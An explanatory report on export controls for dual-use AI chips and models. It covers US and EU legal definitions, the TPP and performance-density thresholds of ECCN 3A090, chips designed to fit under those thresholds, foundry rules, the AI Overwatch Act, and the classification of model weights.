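# Export controls on dual-use AI models and chips, and the security promises attached to them

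## Export controls and the meaning of dual-use

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and a much larger group of things that have ordinary civilian buyers but that armies and weapons programs also want, such as lasers, machine tools and navigation equipment. These are usually called dual-use items. In October 2022 the United States began applying its dual-use controls to the most powerful AI chips, and officials have since tried to bring AI models under the same laws.

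### Chips, models and access

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are well-known examples, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. The model that runs on them is stored as a file of numbers called weights. In 2025, US export officials defined weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model that help determine the model's outputs" (quoted in Mondaq, 2025).

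Training is the process of finding those numbers. To train a language model, chips run it on a vast body of text. The model predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months for a large model. Afterwards, anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Chips cross a border as physical goods and weights cross it as files, but with an API only the questions and answers cross. Export law developed around physical goods and later expanded to cover files. It is harder to apply to access through an API.

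### What the legal texts mean by dual-use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also includes anything usable for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a similar definition, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, under which an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law-enforcement-related ones. European law addresses law enforcement uses in a separate article on surveillance tools that a buyer might use for internal repression.

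In American practice, "dual-use" is a label for export rules that cover more than dual-use items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to *Part 730*, the introduction to the EAR, they also cover purely civilian items and some military items that do not warrant the stricter controls on arms.

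That stricter regime covers munitions, which are, roughly, items designed for military use. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), written by some forty states that coordinate their export controls, includes smooth-bore weapons "specially designed for military use". The U.S. State Department administers a separate U.S. Munitions List. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* notes that an item can also count as a defense item if its performance matches that of something on the U.S. list. An AI chip from a commercial catalog was not designed for an army, and it does not become a munition because armies buy it.

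Taken literally, "can be used" for military purposes covers boots, diesel trucks, canned food and spreadsheets. No licensing office could process all that trade, and stopping it would deny an adversary almost nothing. The policy section of the American statute therefore directs officials to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security, and to do so only as far as necessary.

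The Wassenaar states face the same problem when they choose what to list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) limits the choice to "major or key elements" for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Governments then ask whether they can control the item's export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively, and whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group. They normally leave out items that another control regime already covers.

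Export controls express worries about military use as numbers because the rules need a clear specification. BIS defends its long lists of technical parameters by arguing that exporters can check a product against them without asking an official for a ruling. Much of the detail also comes from lists that several countries share, and common numbers help them apply the same rule. But a number is only a proxy for military usefulness. A chip just below a threshold is nearly as useful as one just above it, and designers who know the threshold can design chips to fall just below it.

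### The working parts of a control system

A control usually starts with a list entry. Each entry on the US Commerce Control List has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the exporter uses the code and the destination to determine whether a sale needs a license. Only a relatively small percentage of exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require a license application. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. The EU's equivalent list is Annex I of its dual-use regulation. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* divides it into ten categories, which range from nuclear materials to propulsion and include electronics and computers.

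The most important destinations for AI chip controls are in Country Group D:5, which lists countries under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 the group had 23 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules also cover Macau. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026 under which the license requirement for advanced chips also applies to firms headquartered in those places, wherever they operate.

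When a sale needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review standard, which sets officials' starting position. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless something counts against it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts without a stated preference for either outcome. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must show why the sale deserves an exception, and under a policy of denial, exceptions are even harder to get.

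The standard for reviewing license applications can change while the list of controlled items stays the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed licenses. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must meet conditions set out in the Federal Register. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The screening condition is a promise about conduct after the sale, and a license is a natural place to attach such a promise.

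Control lists are incomplete, so governments add end-use controls, which depend on an item's intended use or the buyer's identity. In the EU, an unlisted item needs authorization if the authorities have informed the exporter that it is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require authorization.

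The American counterpart, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, depends on the exporter's knowledge. For Russia and Belarus, it applies to any item subject to the EAR, with a policy of denial for nearly everything except food and medicine. For China and four other countries, it applies only to items on a shorter list, with a presumption of denial.

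Under the same rule, BIS can also act on one company at a time by telling an exporter that specified shipments need a license because they carry an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. It gives this notice in an is-informed letter, or orally if a written version follows within two working days. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step toward a public rule. The analysis also treats this power as the likely background to the June 2026 order that led the AI company Anthropic to disable two models. The main attraction of these letters is speed, but the government does not publish them, so competitors, customers and courts may not know what the rule is.

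### Reach beyond the border

American controls still apply after a shipment arrives. Suppose a firm in Thailand lawfully imports a US server. Sending the server on to Vietnam would be a reexport. Passing it to another Thai company, or putting it to a different end-use in Thailand, would be an in-country transfer. Either step may need a new US license, even though no American is a party to it.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under the 2018 act, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, and a demonstration or an oral briefing can be enough. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, are not foreign persons for this purpose. The rule covers knowledge and code, so a visiting engineer can look at a finished chip but may need a license to receive its design.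 The EU's rules on technical assistance address part of the same problem by covering help that a European provider gives to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the Union.

US export rules can cover foreign-made goods in two ways. The first is through the controlled US components they contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* generally covers a foreign product if those components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations. For some sensitive goods, any amount is enough.

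The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which matters far more for AI chips. It covers specified goods made abroad that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. A finished chip could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States or containing any American parts. The rule still gives BIS authority over that sale because American tools and know-how were used to make the chip. The control therefore depends on other countries continuing to use American tools, and on their governments tolerating the application of American law on their territory.

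### Four items against the definition

Export controls work best for items like gas centrifuge parts. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, and the product can fuel a power station or, after further enrichment, a bomb. The parts therefore fall within the European definition of dual-use, which mentions items that assist "in any way" in making nuclear weapons. They have few civilian buyers and unusual physical properties, so a specification can distinguish them from other goods. Ordinary valves and bearings that happen to fit a centrifuge are harder to control. No sensible list would include every valve, so governments have to rely on end-use controls, which work only if the exporter or the government learns where the valve is going.

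A gaming graphics card also meets the definition, because the arithmetic that draws a landscape on a screen can help a drone recognize a vehicle. A ban on all graphics cards would block millions of harmless sales, so regulators sort the cards by computing power and focus on the most powerful. A card below the thresholds can go to most buyers without a license. An exporter that knows the buyer is the Russian army needs a license even for such a card, because the end-use rule for Russia covers every item subject to the EAR. If the buyer is the Chinese army, the rule applies only if the card is on a shorter list of items.

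The hardware of a data center AI chip doesn't reveal its purpose. The owner can train a translation system one month and a targeting system the next, or rent the chip to someone who does. The legal concept of military end-use fits such chips poorly. The European definition centers on building items into military equipment, or using production and test equipment to make and maintain it. Using a chip in a civilian data center to sort an army's intelligence reports arguably falls under neither. The American rule fits better because it also covers military end users, including armed forces and most intelligence organizations, but applying it still requires knowing who is renting the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page for November 16, 2026 announces a rule on this kind of remote access.

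The definition of dual-use fits general chatbots most easily but is least useful when applied to them, because the same model can write a school essay, debug a missile's guidance code and explain a tax form. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that when a foreigner uses a model through an API, it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the computation or the capability. Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government might apply. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based test, they ask only whether the model has a sensitive ability.

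The capability-based test is defensible because no government can take back a capability that has spread, and proof that it was new may come too late. It is also easier to administer, because officials need not survey everything available elsewhere. Its weakness is that, like the phrase "can be used", it is too broad, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. The incremental test is closer to the Wassenaar question of whether an item is available outside the group, and it seems to fit better with a statute whose standard is a significant contribution to military potential. But it requires up-to-date knowledge of rival models, including foreign ones, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have it.

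Officials can judge the centrifuge part mostly from a description of it. To judge the chip or the chatbot, they have to predict before delivery what a buyer will do over several years. One response is to keep some control over the item after that decision. This raises the question of whether exports of AI chips and models should come with rights to intercept them in transit, seize them, or recall or disable them once a buyer has them. Another response is to rely on promises about later misuse. The questions then are who among the buyer, the supplier and their governments should promise what, and what should happen when a promise fails.

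## How AI chips are classified

The US control list classifies AI chips by how much arithmetic they can do, both in total and per square millimeter of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created the entry that uses these measures, ECCN 3A090, in October 2022. The entry now has three paragraphs. Paragraph a covers the most powerful processors, paragraph b covers a range of weaker ones built for data centers, and paragraph c covers the fast memory that sits beside the processors.

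### The two formulas

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, the operation that fills most of a neural network's computing time. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

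MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, usually 16, 8 or 4 bits. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that difference. Counting multiplications and additions separately, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest counts. Exporters must use the speed for "dense" arithmetic, which is often half the advertised figure because makers tend to quote a faster mode that skips zeros.

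Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters, where a die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers adopted about a decade ago, count toward the area.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
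| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that meets the criteria in any row falls under that row's paragraph. Neither paragraph covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

The following results come from Nvidia's data sheets and published die sizes. The area for the two dies of the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, is an estimate because Nvidia has not published an exact figure.

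| Chip | Dense operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | below every line |

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the same TPP figures for the H100 and B200, and gives 54,000 for the newer B300. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeds the 4,800 threshold by only 4 percent.

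In practice, a single-die data center chip can have a TPP of at most just under 2,400 without falling under paragraph b. Under the lower rows of the first table, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 stays out of that paragraph only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon (2,400 divided by 1.6). Standard lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters. A designer could join several dies, but the customer would be paying for a lot of idle silicon.

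### Memory, servers and the ".z" entries

Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added this control, which applies to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 110 square millimeters, so it moves more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

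The HBM control covers memory stacks sold separately, but not memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. An H20 contains 96 gigabytes of HBM, so for several months after December 2024 a Chinese firm could import the memory inside an H20 without the license it needed to import the memory alone.

Few customers buy bare chips, so ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain a 3A090 processor. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt machines with only one such chip. BIS refused because buyers could then get controlled chips by having them built into larger products, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry is limited to general-purpose computers, a category in which BIS does not include DNA sequencers or network routers.

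The ".z" entries address overlap between entries. A server that encrypts data may belong under an encryption entry instead of a computer entry, and the encryption entry may have much looser rules. In 2022 BIS tried to solve this with a general phrase about any other listed item that met the chip thresholds. A year later it added a paragraph z to nine existing entries. For example, a mass-market product with encryption is ordinarily 5A992, but if it contains a 3A090 chip, it is 5A992.z and the chip's license requirements apply to it.

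The license requirement for paragraph c applies to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, for processors, the November 2026 rule restored earlier license requirements for three country groups that raise national security, missile or arms embargo concerns, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have a US headquarters or a US parent, and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that would have required licenses for the top chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced that framework.

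### Chips built to fit the rule

The 2022 version of 3A090 instead covered a chip only if its arithmetic performance reached the same level of 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense. A large model does not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips must train it together and constantly swap intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle.

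Nvidia responded within weeks. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the full arithmetic speed that TPP measures. Chinese companies could lawfully buy both for about a year, and engineers found ways to schedule work so that the slower links mattered less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

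The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in a 2025 rule that it had learned of chips offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Its October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed condition, so a chip's computing performance alone could trigger the control. The revision also introduced a measure called performance density, which the law firm Baker McKenzie says was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones.

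If Nvidia split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so paragraph a would cover it. Splitting the H100 into ten would avoid the controls, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and density does not matter below 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which is the expense the rule is meant to impose.

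Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the new test's limits. It uses the same large die as the H100 with most of the computing power turned off, which lowers both TPP and performance density. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP above 1,600. The H20 keeps the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second and has higher memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

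The thresholds have never covered the H20, so the US government restricted its sale by letter. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials had required it to get a license to sell the H20 to China and other restricted countries. The requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials said they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. In July, the company said officials had promised to grant the licenses.

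The letter closed the gap quickly, but Nvidia had designed a product around published limits and then found that the government cared about different ones. Public policy has since adopted the new measures in a limited way. Under the January 2026 review policy for H200-class sales to China, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The entry for processors in 3A090 still has no memory bandwidth criterion.

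### What foundries must assume

Nvidia knows what its own chips can do, but a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, often does not know how powerful those chips will be. BIS explained in January 2025 that contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that the finished chip's performance can be hard to determine even with the file. The customer may also have another firm package the chip, a stage at which several dies can be combined into one much more powerful product.

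Until then BIS had relied on foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and ask questions. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and that customers misstated what they were ordering. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order had matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

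The January 2025 rule reversed the burden. When a foundry or a packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything newer, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. It can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is approved or authorized, and attests that the TPP and density are below the thresholds. BIS approves designers individually. Authorized designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, must not be owned from a restricted country, and must agree to give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.
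- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than total processing performance (TPP), but a manufacturer can check it. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimeter by the area of the die. The estimate may be too high, but if it is still below the limit, nobody has to rely on the customer's word.

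The November 2026 rule closed the two routes based on transistor counts to designers located in, or with their ultimate parent in, any of the three country groups of concern or the five newly controlled countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those designers generally have to be approved or authorized. The rule also requires a license for 3A090.a chips from a designer that is neither, wherever the chips are going. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli firms cannot qualify as authorized because of where they are based, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

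Suppose a Singaporean startup designs a phone processor with 12 billion transistors. In October 2026, its foundry could count the transistors and ship the chip. Now the startup needs approval as a designer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though the chip is the same. The rules for authorized designers will also tighten soon. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the cutoff from April to December 31, 2026, after which a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days.

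Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments on hold, including some to designers outside China, while it checked customers against the new rule. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware overstates the rule by describing it as an expansion to all chips made on these processes, because designers in most allied countries can still use the transistor count. But the article is right that chips made on processes about ten years old now go into televisions and cars, and many of the affected chips will have nothing to do with AI.

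BIS has good reason to distrust transistor counts, because a customer can order several dies that are each below the limit and try to have them combined later. Preventing this burdens small designers in the countries concerned, and how much depends mainly on how fast BIS approves them.

### Does the number track military usefulness?

BIS justifies the thresholds by arguing that powerful chips train powerful models, which can improve weapons design, military planning and logistics. Supercomputers built from such chips can also simulate nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In the 2023 rule, BIS responded to a commenter who objected that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this may be true of certain weapons, but said that the most advanced ones, and the computers used to design them, depend on advanced chips.

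Performance thresholds are a reasonable way to control chips for a simulation center, but they work poorly for drones. A network that recognizes vehicles in a video feed is small and has to run on a few watts. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots, does about 138 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100. That is below every threshold, and the module is not a data center product. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin computer in a Russian attack drone. Only the end-use rule for Russia could cover such a sale.

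TPP is also a better measure of a chip's performance in training than in inference, which means running a finished model. A language model generates one word or fragment of a word at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's weights from memory. With one user and a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read all the weights about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 is therefore faster for this task, though its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's. Serving many users at once favors the H100 more, because each reading of the weights serves a whole batch of requests and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the H20 would outperform the H100 by more than 20 percent in running language models.

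Inference matters more than it did in 2022 because newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them partly by having them generate and grade huge numbers of attempts. Both use a great deal of inference. The April 2025 letter covered memory and links, so it described what makes a chip valuable for this work better than 3A090 does.

Large numbers of weaker chips can make up for some of the difference. About seven H20s can do as much arithmetic per second as one H100. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, can perform about 300 quadrillion operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the Huawei system needs about four times as much electricity. A state with plenty of power stations can supply that much for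 a military project, but finds it harder to do so across a whole economy. BIS knows that 3A090 applies to chips individually, and its new rule on remote access counts the TPP of whole data centers instead.

Gaming cards raise the opposite worry, that the rule catches harmless goods. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under paragraph a even though Nvidia sells it for video games. BIS eased the problem with a license exception for such cards, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips. Instead of relying on the exception, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with about 11 percent fewer computing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is well above 5.92, so a data center chip with the same figures would need a license.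 The rule treats the two differently because of how the maker designed and marketed them, but a buyer can still use large numbers of gaming cards for data center work.

The 4,800 TPP threshold has not changed since 2022. The A100 barely exceeded it, while the B300 exceeds it elevenfold. If the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, the threshold should rise as the best chips improve, and a chip from 2020 should eventually be free to export. It should stay the same, or even fall, if the aim is to deny China a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. American officials have expressed both aims. BIS promises to review its parameters regularly, and in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible". Allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, looks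 more like the first aim.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a fair proxy for how cheaply a chip can train a large model, but a poor one for the chip's value in most other military uses. The TPP thresholds are worth having if large models and large simulations will matter a lot in war, but they give little protection against the small systems that armies already use.

### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

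The clearest sign that the controls have had an effect is in the supply of computing power. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing performance of known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Its survey covered only a minority of the world's chips, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, so China's true share may be higher.

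The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report* compared test scores. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MMMU, which includes questions about images, it fell from 13.5 to 8.1. The MMLU result is weak evidence about the frontier, since top models were by then close to the maximum score. Epoch's index combines many tests and is the better guide.

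Neither number measures the effect of the controls, which depends on how far behind Chinese developers would have been with unlimited chips. They might have lagged anyway, because following is easier than leading, or they might have caught up. The controls also had gaps from the start. The H800 was legal to export to China for a year and the H20 for longer, smugglers moved restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies rented others in Southeast Asian data centers.

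Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed after repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. This is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt. But DeepSeek's success with 2,048 H800s is good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with the chips it can still get. I think the controls probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, cost them a lot of money, and limited how many users they could serve, but didn't keep them from building strong models.

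The main argument against the controls is that they strengthen the competitors they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. When it can no longer buy them, Huawei gains customers, revenue and thousands of engineers who find the faults in its software. BIS accepted this risk in 2023, writing that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps and that it had targeted key items China did not make. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

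However, market share and capability can change independently. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia, by comparison, was selling millions. Huawei's manufacturers lack the best lithography machines and have trouble getting high-bandwidth memory, and other American controls target both.

Selling more chips is also unlikely to stop the substitution. China's government was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022. When Washington reopened H20 sales in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chips. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the quarter that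 ended in October. The controls very likely sped up a policy Beijing had already chosen, and it is not clear that relaxing them now would slow it down.

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can change all of these thresholds by rule, without congressional approval or advance public comment. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. According to Eastland, it would bar sales of Blackwell-caliber chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips remotely, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added language on overseas data centers. On December 3, 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, but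 this year's version was not law as of early December.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a version that worked mainly through licenses. It was modeled on the procedure for major arms sales abroad, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Commerce would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January.

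The activist Laura Loomer attacked the bill for giving Congress a veto over chip sales, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post that accused it of limiting the president's authority. The veto is weaker than Loomer suggested, because a president who wants a sale can refuse to sign the joint resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override. The ban is stronger. A president can currently allow Blackwell sales to China as part of a trade deal by changing BIS's policy, but under the act the president would have to wait 18 months or go through Congress.

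A fixed ban would also write the weaknesses of the present thresholds into law. Nvidia has already moved from Blackwell to a more advanced generation, Vera Rubin. Over 18 months the banned chips will get older, while Chinese chips and methods improve. If the act defines Blackwell caliber mainly by arithmetic speed, Nvidia or a competitor could reduce that speed and keep the memory and links that customers want, as Nvidia did with the H20. BIS could respond to such a chip with another letter, as it did in April 2025, if the officials in charge at the time wanted to.

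## How AI models are classified

As of early December 2026, no entry on the US control list covers AI models. An entry for the weights of very large models existed from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. When the Trump administration decided in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two American models, it sent the developer a letter instead of using the entry. Model developers have no published formula or table of thresholds like those for chips, so they have to guess what officials will object to.

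### Code, weights, services and answers

A rule on AI models must specify which part of the system it covers. It could cover the weights, or the human-written source code that defines the network's structure and runs its training. Most people use "model" to mean the running service, which combines weights and code with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. A rule could also cover the service's capabilities or its particular answers.

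US export law divides what it controls into goods, software and technology. Technology means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Software includes both source code and object code, the version a computer executes, but of the two, only source code falls under the rule on disclosures to foreign persons inside the United States. Weights resemble object code in that nobody can read them, yet they hold most of what makes a model valuable. BIS classified them as technology in January 2025, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

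Access to a model through a hosted service is harder to classify than the model's weights, because users never receive the weights. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that policymakers are therefore shifting their attention from the weights to how models are used, which makes companies responsible for monitoring their customers.

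A Just Security essay on model outputs argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that US law already controls, regardless of what happens to the weights. For example, if a chatbot explains to a user in Tehran how to machine a centrifuge rotor, the explanation may be controlled technology. Export law is designed for transfers of fixed information from a known sender to a known recipient, but a chatbot generates new text on request for users whose identities may be unknown.

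### The threshold for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, does about 4 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month.

Developers can estimate the total before they start:

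C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses per fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments in the training data. Predicting a fragment takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per weight. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion weights per fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model when the rule came out, took about 3.8 × 10^25.

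The entry excluded open-weight models. It also excluded closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful open-weight model, since a license requirement achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free. *The Open-Weight Paradox* correctly objects that these exclusions left most open AI development outside the system, but BIS had little choice, because US export law generally does not cover published technology.

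A companion rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced abroad with controlled American chips. If a French firm had trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips in Norway, it would have needed an American license or one of the rule's exceptions to send the weights to Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model.

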